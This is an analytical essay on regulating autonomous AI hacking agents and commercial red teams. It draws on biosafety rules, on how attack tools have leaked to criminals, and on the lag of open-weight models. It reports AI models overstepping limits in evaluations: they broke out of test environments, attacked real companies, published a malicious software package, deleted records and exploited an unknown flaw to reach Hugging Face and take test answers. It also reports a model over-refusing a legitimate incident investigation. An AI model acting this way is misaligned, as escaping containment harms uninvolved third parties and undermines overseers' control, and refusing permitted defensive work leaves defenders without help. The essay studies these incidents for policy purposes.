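On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was. They reportedly used it regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

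David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have got in, which is a guess. The intruders reportedly got in through a contractor, not one of those companies, so stricter customer checks would not have stopped them. But Lindner's general point holds, because every approved firm adds staff, devices and suppliers that someone could exploit.

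The group used the model through a service and did not obtain a copy, so the headline's word "leaked" overstates what happened. A developer that notices misuse can shut off a service, but not a downloaded model. In this case, outsiders apparently noticed the misuse before the developer did.

Since then both companies have tightened account security. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for Red Team Access. OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says they must also pass a government ID check. These measures make it harder to steal an approved user's account, but they don't protect against a careless vendor. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

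### When the safeguards stop a defender

In July, Anthropic's Opus model refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, so the company continued the investigation with an open-weight model that no developer was monitoring. Hugging Face could switch more easily than most organizations because hosting such models is its business, whereas a hospital in the same position might have lost days.

The problem affected more than one company. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. The developers have responded by approving defenders in advance, and both Daybreak Blue and Defense Access now cover incident response. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is slow for a company with an intruder in its network, so a company would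 have to enrol before an intrusion. Anthropic also warns that even approved users may have permitted work refused.

### Proposals for a halt

Some people would go further and not build certain agents at all. They rarely single out commercial red teams, and the clearest statements come from campaigns about AI in general. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. This restricts what a system can do, however it is used, so a client's consent would make no difference. Read literally, it would rule out a strong commercial agent even if the agent never left the firm's servers.

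The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. That demand is much weaker than limiting the strongest agents to a few vetted users, and a red team could meet it by keeping its agent contained.

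AI companies have also accepted that some abilities might justify stopping development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that most of its members' safety frameworks set a threshold at AI systems that can carry out attacks from start to finish without human help. XBOW advertises something close to this. Crossing such a threshold usually leads to more safeguards, but the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said that the company would halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability in testing. It has since released the model with safeguards.

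Vetting users can't guarantee that an agent will never escape or reach criminals, as not building it would. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards could be misused or could act against their users' intentions, which is known as misalignment.

A halt limited to offensive agents would be hard to carry out. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so preventing that ability would probably mean holding back general-purpose models too. Governments could more easily stop companies from giving models the kind of extra training in attacks that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's mixed test results suggest that this restriction would deprive defenders of some specialised skill but leave the general model with most of the ability that worries supporters of a halt.

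## Whether laboratory rules fit software firms

Each of the main proposals for controlling offensive agents has a counterpart in biology. The United States refuses to fund the most dangerous experiments, Canada licenses laboratories, and the American select agent rules confine certain germs to registered laboratories with vetted staff. A rule that works for a virology laboratory may fail for a software company, but even then the comparison can be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of attempts to apply the history of nuclear technology to AI, finds that such analogies can help by showing what won't work.

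### Earlier proposals to borrow the rules

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) suggested that AI researchers might assess the risks of some results before publishing them, as biologists already did, and gave digital security as a likely area. They also suggested letting people use a risky capability through a central service without seeing how it works, and sharing some research only with organisations that meet security standards and perhaps accept inspections. Their example was AI for hacking, which trusted organisations could use to find flaws. Project Glasswing did much the same in 2026. It was run by Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the paper's 26 authors.

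Brundage and colleagues offered these ideas as questions to study, and they most admired biology's open debate over gain-of-function research. They were warier of legal controls. They wrote that AI, like cryptography, runs on ordinary computers, has no physical form and has many legitimate uses, and they therefore warned against export controls like those of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis went further in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), adapting the seven results that trigger review of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to language models. Resistance to treatment or detection became unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, and a change in the hosts a germ can infect became a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model. They classified research on powerful generative AI as DURC by these criteria but did not want to prohibit it.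 They wanted developers to test models for deliberate abuse and publish the results, and clear rules for sharing responsibility among everyone from the programmers to the final user.

The rewriting is rather loose in places. A germ's host range concerns what it can attack, but the AI version concerns who can launch an attack. A category that includes every powerful model also doesn't help a reviewer decide which projects to examine. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves see much of the label's value as symbolic and political. They add that earlier DURC guidance had little lasting effect on science, partly because biologists were told to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

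### What would trigger a review

Six features of the work largely determine which rules could fit.

| Feature | Research on dangerous germs | Red teaming with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | A listed germ or a listed kind of result | None in general law |
| Leverage over the developer | Mostly public research funding | Clients, model developers and insurers |
| Containment | A physical sample in a secure room | Software that needs a network to do its job |
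| Cost of copying | Equipment, materials and skilled staff | Almost nothing for the scaffold, plus fees or hardware for the model |
| Pace of change | Projects usually run for years | Stronger models appear every few months |
| Repair of harm | Nobody can recall an outbreak | Makers can fix flaws, but stolen data stays stolen |

Biology projects usually face extra review when scientists predict a dangerous result. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) explains that, under policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC), scientists assess whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen. This test separates projects fairly well because most biologists are not trying to make anything dangerous. Red teams, however, set out to build software that breaks into computers, so a similar test would subject all their work to review.

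A rule for agents would have to depend on how capable the agent is, for example whether it can break into a hardened network without help. AISI and Irregular already measure such capabilities, but they reached somewhat different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, so the same agent could exceed the rule's limit on one test but not on another.

Lists of dangerous items would work even less well for AI than they do in biology. Participants in the workshop run by Gillum and colleagues wanted a list of germs for guidance, but one worried that people would treat anything missing from it as "automatically okay". A list of germs stays useful for years because germs such as anthrax change little, whereas a list of dangerous models would be out of date within months. A list of scaffolds would be worse, since the same scaffold can be weak or strong depending on the model inside it.

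### Unpredictable behaviour, impact and users

Even with a sensible trigger, the reviewer would have to judge what an agent might do. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are "indeterminate", or open-ended, in their behaviour, impact and users all at once.

**Behaviour.** A conventional scanner gives much the same result each time it runs on the same system. An agent may act differently on each run, and the model's explanation for an action may be made up afterwards. A reviewer would therefore need many test runs. An agent that stays within scope on all of 12 runs could still stray on as many as 22% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in AISI's hardest test. Even 1% would be a high rate for a product that sends out thousands of agents at once.

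**Impact.** A traditional exploit attacks one known flaw, so a reviewer can see what it threatens and its author can wait for a fix before releasing it. An agent pursues an abstract goal with a wide range of tools. Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students penetration testing, and no reviewer could list everything that a student or an agent might later break into.

Attacking a network used to take years of training, which usually included some professional ethics. Now a beginner can tell a model to write the exploit and skip both the technical and the ethical training.

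Older tools were open-ended in some of these ways but not all. A fuzzer, which feeds software unusual input until something fails, may find almost any kind of flaw, but it only produces a report. Running a scanner in a power plant can have catastrophic effects, but few people can get into the plant.

Research on germs is unpredictable too. One participant quoted by Gillum and colleagues complained that scientists often can't know what an experiment will produce until they have done it and repeated it. The impact of a new pathogen is also open-ended. But laboratory rules can rely on a limited number of users, because a scientist needs a laboratory. So the argument's point about users is its strongest reason for treating agents differently from germs.

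### What a copy costs

Happe and colleagues point out that the expense of setting up a biological laboratory limits abuse, whereas an off-the-shelf model costs very little to start using or to spread. Happe and Cito's *Cochise* (2026) describes their own prototype, a scaffold of only 630 lines that anyone may copy and alter under an open-source licence.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the barriers in biology are lower. They quote a 2007 report in which the National Research Council described the materials and equipment for a biological attack as cheap, low-tech and widely available. They think the problem is even worse with language models. If the main barrier in biology is skill, which can't be downloaded, the two views are compatible.

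But those 630 lines do not include a model. Someone who copies Cochise still has to rent a strong model, whose developer may refuse, or run a weaker one. Germs are harder to obtain than agents, but they may be harder to stop, because an escaped germ copies itself while most agents need someone to pay for the computing.

### A new model inside an approved agent

The thought experiment about a tool-maker whose safeguards fail after someone changes the model is mainly about blame. Happe and colleagues stipulate that the tool-maker took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen what the new model could do or how it would get around the safeguards. They argue that the tool-maker still helped cause the harm, but that blaming it would mean judging it by knowledge it did not have at the time.

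A regulator would have difficulty because the tool-maker would still hold a valid approval, and if the review had covered only the tool, nobody would have broken a rule. This scenario is plausible, since newer models made Cochise succeed 16 to 25 times as often.

Laboratory rules no longer depend on a single approval. Under the July 2026 policy, lead scientists must continuously evaluate whether their work falls into a restricted category, as Infection Control Today (2026) reports. A supplier's update can make an AI agent more dangerous, which isn't true of a strain in a freezer, but the limits of one-time approval are a poor reason to reject the laboratory model because the continuing duty to evaluate is the better part of it.

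Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a similar duty for AI. A finding would apply only to a particular version, with its components, connected tools and permitted uses, and an updated model would have to be reviewed again. If each review of an agent took 300 runs, a company that changes models as often as XBOW might have to spend $50,000 several times a year. XBOW could probably afford that, but a small competitor might not be able to.

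Some of Happe and colleagues' advice to toolmakers could reduce this burden. They want toolmakers to test at least two models and name the exact ones, so that others can tell how much of the agent's ability comes from the scaffold. They also want toolmakers to state which actions the scaffold blocks and which it can't prevent because they depend on the model. A reviewer could then check the scaffold's restrictions thoroughly once. After each change of model, the reviewer could concentrate on the actions the scaffold can't prevent and on whether the new model can get around the restrictions.

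### Containment and repair

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, uses a satirical scenario to contrast the AI industry's recent record with that of her own field, which works under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. But she is defending her profession, and GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as persistent and well documented, though most do little harm.

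Biologists have a graded system of precautions, called biosafety levels, that runs from ordinary benches to sealed laboratories where staff wear pressurised suits. Happe and colleagues suggest something similar for the most dangerous offensive abilities. This could work while a firm is developing or evaluating an agent, since stronger agents could be kept on more isolated networks. It would help much less on a paid job, because a red team has to let its agent into the client's live systems and can't do all its work in isolation as a virologist can.

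Software flaws can be fixed faster than a population can be made immune to a new virus. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. A fix doesn't recover stolen records or undo the harm to a patient whose hospital lost its computer systems, but most damage from a stray agent would probably be limited and possible to compensate. That is a good reason to make the rules for most agents lighter than those for dangerous germs.

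### Review boards inside firms

American pathogen research relies on a review committee at each university, and a red team could set up its own. Some technology companies have created review bodies, and *Human participants in AI research* (2023) mentions those at Microsoft Research, from 2013, and Google DeepMind, from 2019. These resemble the boards that protect people who take part in experiments. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), such boards focus more on direct effects on participants than on later uses of the research. That would be the wrong emphasis for a red team, because the client, its nearest equivalent to a participant, has already consented, and the people who need protection are outsiders.

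Employees on an internal board can get information easily and know how the company works. But *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) warns that management can disband such a board, that the board can't enforce its decisions, and that its members have little protection if they give unwelcome advice. A small firm might not even be able to staff a board. The July policy requires a committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest, and a start-up that pays its engineers partly in shares might have none.

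Outside experts may have conflicts too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many own shares in leading AI companies, and recommends public registers of interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. Kalkar and colleagues add that there are few qualified evaluators, and that many know the companies' staff socially and share their views about risk. The people best able to judge a red team's agent may well work for its competitors.

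Trade secrecy is a bigger problem for red teams than for universities, because red teams sell their methods, while scientists generally want to publish. Under a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, reviewers would give their full findings to the company and an oversight body, and also to the relevant regulator or court if the company has something to correct. The public would get a short statement of what the reviewers tested, the result and its limits. If a company withheld evidence, the reviewers could report that they had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding it. A separate panel, paid from a common fund, would examine disputed findings. Kalkar and colleagues designed the proposal for AI developers and the businesses that use AI, but it would probably suit red teams better than a board in each firm.

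Any board also depends on what the firm tells it. A participant quoted by Gillum and colleagues predicted that scientists would become "wordsmiths" who describe their work in ways that avoid review. A company with a product to launch would have at least as much reason to avoid review this way.

### Which rules carry over

**Review before work starts** fits a firm's larger decisions, such as giving an agent a dangerous new ability or moving to a much stronger model, but not each client's test, which may last a day. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes such a review for biological research that uses AI, with reviewers considering safer alternatives. Considering alternatives would be useful for red teams too, because a client that only wants a list of flaws may not need the strongest available model.

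Making a named person responsible may be even more useful for software than for biology. Happe and colleagues describe how responsibility spreads among the customer, the tool-maker and the model's developer, so each can blame the others. They suggest that whoever delegates a task to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, as an employer does for an employee's. A firm could name one officer to sign for each combination of model, scaffold and permitted targets, much as scientists and university officials sign for pathogen research.

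Incident reporting is the laboratory rule that fits software firms best, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do. A rule could require a firm to stop and report within 24 hours, as pathogen researchers must, if its agent touched a system outside its scope or showed an ability reviewers had not expected.

The American method of enforcing laboratory rules does not suit software firms. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that DURC rules rely on government funding, while private money pays for most generative AI. Private money also funds firms like XBOW, which would lose little if they could not apply for research grants. A government would need a law that binds private firms directly, as Canada's does, or would have to work through the clients and model developers that red teams depend on.

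Researchers still disagree about whether even a well-enforced version would achieve much. Happe and colleagues think review is worthwhile for the most dangerous abilities. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also support a DURC framework, but they doubt that any framework can be enforced effectively when so many people in different countries can build on these models.

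## Whether tools built for testing reach attackers

The effect of rules for commercial red teams on crime depends on whether criminals need the tools those teams build. Older tools give some cause for worry, because ransomware gangs have relied for years on Cobalt Strike, a product for professional testers. But in the AI-agent attacks that researchers have documented since 2025, the attackers mostly used free programs, few of which came from a commercial red team.

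### Four routes to an attacker

A firm may publish its tool, which lets attackers download it. In May 2021 British and American agencies reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service was using Sliver, a free attack tool from the American testing firm Bishop Fox. A government could require approval before a firm publishes an agent, since nobody can recall a program after strangers have downloaded it. But the rule would bind only firms in that government's own country.

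A firm may also unknowingly sell its tool to attackers. In 2022 the security researcher Vitali Kremez told the news site BleepingComputer that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to buy licences for Brute Ratel, a commercial attack tool. A licensing law could require firms to check their customers, and export controls already push them to do so for some sales abroad. A firm that keeps the agent on its own servers can also cut off a customer it has misjudged.

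Customer checks don't stop a thief, or an honest customer's employee who leaks the program. Security rules could help, for example by limiting which staff can copy an agent and requiring the firm to report a theft at once, as American laboratories must if someone steals a select agent (a regulated pathogen or toxin).

Finally, someone may see that an agent works and build their own. Rules for red teams can hardly prevent this, because the imitator doesn't need the original, and a working scaffold can be as short as Cochise. Limits on publishing methods might slow imitators a little, and restricting the strongest models would probably slow them more.

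### How criminals got Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network and controls its machines remotely. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the program dates from 2012, and the software company Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra vets buyers before selling them a licence, but most criminals who used it downloaded pirated copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces.

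Britain's National Crime Agency wrote in July 2024 that these pirated copies had been the "go-to" intrusion tool for criminals since the mid-2010s. The legal product comes with free training guides and videos, so criminals who pirated it needed little skill or money. Investigators have found it in cases involving the well-known malware Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti. Microsoft says attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's health service in 2021, taking over more than 80% of the IT system and forcing over 100,000 people offline. The company also counted attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices with such copies over two years.

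In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among health organisations, obtained a US court order against people pirating Fortra's tool, Cobalt Strike. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) explains that the order let them seize internet domains that criminals were using to run the software. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a new approach for the company, which had previously targeted the control servers of particular malware families and was now helping Fortra remove illegal copies of its own product.

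Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation. In one week, an operation led by the National Crime Agency targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries and took down 593 (86%).

In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains and were taking down copies, on average, within a week of finding them in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

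These are Fortra's figures about its own product, and it gives no starting number. They also count copies rather than attacks. A gang that loses Cobalt Strike can switch to Sliver or Brute Ratel, or hide its copy better, so any fall in ransomware was probably much smaller than 80%. Still, the campaign is the best evidence that a toolmaker can make misuse harder after attackers have obtained its product. It started seven or eight years after the piracy became common, and an earlier start might have prevented a good deal of harm.

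Repeating this with agents would be difficult. The court case relied partly on copyright, which would help XBOW if someone stole its code but would be little use to a developer whose open-source licence lets anyone copy the program. The police could also look for the control servers that pirated copies of Cobalt Strike need. Investigators can recognise many of these servers from outside, and almost nobody has an honest reason to run one without a licence, whereas many people have honest reasons to run a free AI agent.

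### What the thieves took from FireEye

On 8 December 2020 the American security firm FireEye announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients. While investigating the theft, FireEye uncovered a much larger espionage campaign that had entered thousands of organisations through software from SolarWinds. The United States attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

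FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules for detecting the stolen tools, and a list of 16 known flaws for defenders to fix first. It said that none of the tools exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that some were modified versions of public programs, and that it had seen no sign of the thieves using the tools. No major attack with them has become publicly known since.

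The theft of American government tools did much more harm. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread with an exploit that the National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published. The agency had kept the underlying flaw secret for years, so the leak gave criminals something they could not easily have found themselves. FireEye's stolen tools, by contrast, gave the thieves few abilities that a capable intelligence service would have lacked.

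A stolen agent would probably fall between these two cases. The scaffold might save a thief some months of work, but it contains no secret flaw that would let them into every unpatched machine. Detection rules like FireEye's would work less well against an agent, because they match fixed code and an agent can write different commands each time it runs. However, a stolen scaffold still needs a model, whereas FireEye's tools worked as soon as the thieves had them.

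### The agents that attackers have used

For a while, Villager seemed likely to become a testing tool that attackers widely used, as Cobalt Strike had. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) traced it to Cyberspike, a Chinese group that was selling a red-team product in 2023. Villager connects common testing tools to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and lets users type a goal in plain language. Cyberspike put it in the main public library of Python software on 23 July 2025, and people and machines had downloaded it 10,030 times by the time Regalado and Rousseau published their findings on 11 September.

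Regalado and Rousseau, who work for a company that sells AI security, name no victims. They treat Villager's presence on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, as confirmation that attackers had it, but defenders upload files there too. The download counts are also weak evidence. Villager has averaged about 200 downloads a day since its release, but Regalado and Rousseau saw only a little over 200 every three days during their investigation. An early burst of downloads would fit automated copying and curious researchers at least as well as growing interest among criminals.

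It is also doubtful that Cyberspike was a commercial red team in the usual sense. The company behind it had left almost no trace of ordinary business, and its earlier product contained AsyncRAT, a remote-control program popular with criminals. Villager may therefore have been built for attackers from the start, with the red-team label as cover. Vetting the owners might have revealed this, but a Chinese licensing office would have had to do it.

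HexStrike AI is the open-source work of one researcher, Muhammad Osama, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* (2025), so it did not come from a commercial red team. Check Point's *Hexstrike-AI*, a report by a security vendor, describes dark-web posts in which, within hours of the tool's release, attackers discussed using it to exploit newly disclosed flaws. Some claimed that it cut the work from days to under ten minutes. Criminals exaggerate on such forums, and the posts do not show that any break-in succeeded because of HexStrike.

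Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) provides stronger evidence, drawing partly on Google's work for companies that attackers have broken into. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it found that a China-linked group had used HexStrike and another agent, Strix, to probe a Japanese technology firm autonomously. Strix is also open source, but its makers sell a hosted version too. This case is therefore the closest this record comes to a real attacker using a commercial red team's agent, and the group had access to Strix because its makers had published it.

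Two months later, an attacker used an AI agent against Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io, a security firm, and the researcher Bob Diachenko found the attacker's files on an unprotected server and describe the operation in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). The attacker had switched off the prompts that ask a person to approve risky commands. The agent then surveyed machines inside the ministry, searched a directory that held personnel records and looked for ways to gain more control.

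The investigators concluded that the attacker had compromised several of the ministry's systems, but they could not tell how the attacker first got in. They recovered 585 files. Many were conventional attack tools and scripts, and only five were in the folder of the agent's results. The case is good evidence that an attacker let an agent explore a government network unattended, but it doesn't show that the agent carried out the original break-in. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* adds that the researchers found no sign of stolen data and that the ministry has not acknowledged the incident.

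Hermes, the agent in the Thai case, was a general-purpose agent that the AI company Nous Research released in February 2026. By July it was one of the most widely used agents of its kind. No rule for red teams would have covered it, because it was not a security product. Hunt.io can recognise Hermes control panels on the internet, and one search returned about 5,900 records from a single month, but most of them presumably belong to people doing nothing wrong.

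Paganini (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents*, summarises a warning from the security firm Resecurity that testing agents, including Strix and XBOW, are increasingly available to criminals. Anyone can download Strix, but XBOW sells only access to its agent, and the summary describes no attack in which a criminal used that agent. In the cases above, no attacker obtained an agent that a commercial red team had kept on its own servers.

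### Whether attackers would have had agents anyway

The strongest evidence that tools built for testing would reach attackers comes from attackers who built their systems entirely from free parts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes one who combined Hermes with DeepSeek, set up four other Chinese models and hardly used Western ones. When the first attack failed, the agent searched for other known flaws without being asked. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) mentions a similar finding by the security firm Dream, that open-source agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

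Open-weight models also have weak safeguards against misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. These models are fairly cheap to run, too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on a practice network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the older Anthropic models it roughly matched.

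A commercial tool can still help attackers when a free alternative exists. Metasploit was free years before Cobalt Strike existed, yet criminals pirated Cobalt Strike, presumably because a polished product with good instructions saved them work. For the same reason, they might steal a commercial agent that coordinates thousands of attempts and checks its own results.

How much a thief would gain depends on what is stolen. A stolen scaffold running on an open-weight model would probably perform well below the original product, though it might still beat Hermes at breaking into networks. A thief would gain more by stealing an open-weight model that a red team had trained further for hacking, because the thief could keep it for good and no developer could switch it off.

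The most valuable thing an attacker could steal from a red team may be its login to OpenAI or Anthropic, which would give the attacker one of the strongest models with most of its refusals removed, at least until somebody noticed. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly used it for two weeks. Rules that protect accounts therefore seem more useful than rules that protect scaffolds, and the model developers already impose account rules on vetted customers.

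### What a delay of six or seven months is worth

If attackers can't steal access to the strongest models, they have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking ability. If that lag held, anyone could download a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027.

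Other estimates are similar. In July, AISI put the lag at four months on short tests of particular skills and just under seven months on simulated networks. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months. But CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The gap can look much smaller on a single benchmark. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of developing exploits.

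Open models lag considerably in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. The best models could handle tasks of roughly three hours, and that length was doubling every 5.7 months. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. AISI warns, however, that its own figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

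AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. For comparison, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* notes that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. A six-month lag is three times as long. In that time, a company that uses a restricted model to search its own systems could find and repair many flaws before criminals had an equally good tool. But WannaCry's victims had not installed the fix in the two months it was available. An organisation that takes a year to update its computers would gain little from a six-month delay.

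The advantage also ends at different times for different tasks. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, which was not public, could build eight working exploits from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but vetted users no longer seem to be the only ones able to mount this kind of attack.

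Red teams have little influence over how long the lag lasts, which depends mainly on how fast developers improve open-weight models and how soon they release them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing the weights publicly.

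## Whether testers can contain their own agents

An agent can harm strangers even if no criminal gets hold of it. In 2026, AI models from four companies entered real organisations' systems while Irregular was testing how well the models could hack. Nobody had ordered an attack on those organisations, and they had not agreed to one.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until late July.

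After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in six runs. Four of those runs hit the same company. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

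In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in the main public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last of the six runs, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the system as real.

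These break-ins took little skill. Anthropic says Claude exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, but the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic also says the library's own security systems removed the package automatically, whereas the journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, links to his newspaper story crediting a man from Vienna with stopping it. In both accounts, someone or something outside the test stopped the package, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular was watching the run as it happened.

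Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that low rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic hasn't said in how many of those runs a model had both an open connection and a reason to look beyond its target. The review also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

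Anthropic (2026) then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity, so the total remains four incidents in seven runs. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some records during its attack.

The OpenAI model that mistook a real website for part of an Irregular test then found and used credentials for operating the site, according to OpenAI. Meta's model broke into an outside service, and Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. The total number of victims is uncertain, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real site, and they may be describing the same site.

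### Seven weeks of separate announcements

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers all of these intrusions one issue and says it told the developers in late July. The public heard about the intrusions one company at a time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | First known intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
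| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that its model was involved |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

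In Anthropic's case, the developer told the tester about the internet connection, which might have stayed open much longer if OpenAI's accident had not prompted Anthropic to search its records. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). About six months had passed between the first known intrusion and the discovery of the fault.

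Irregular was also slow to say how many clients the fault had affected. In early August, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked the company whether other clients had the same problem, and a spokesperson declined to answer. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Confidentiality clauses may explain the silence, but outsiders did not learn about the fourth developer for another six weeks.

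Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement from Irregular arguing that what the evaluations had uncovered "only further demonstrates the need for rigorous testing". The models do need rigorous testing, but the main thing the incidents revealed about Irregular was that it had not checked its own network.

### Two accidents without Irregular

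The Hugging Face intrusion had a different cause. OpenAI was running the test itself, in an environment it describes as highly isolated, with a controlled route for installing software as the only outside access. Its models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to take the answers to the test.

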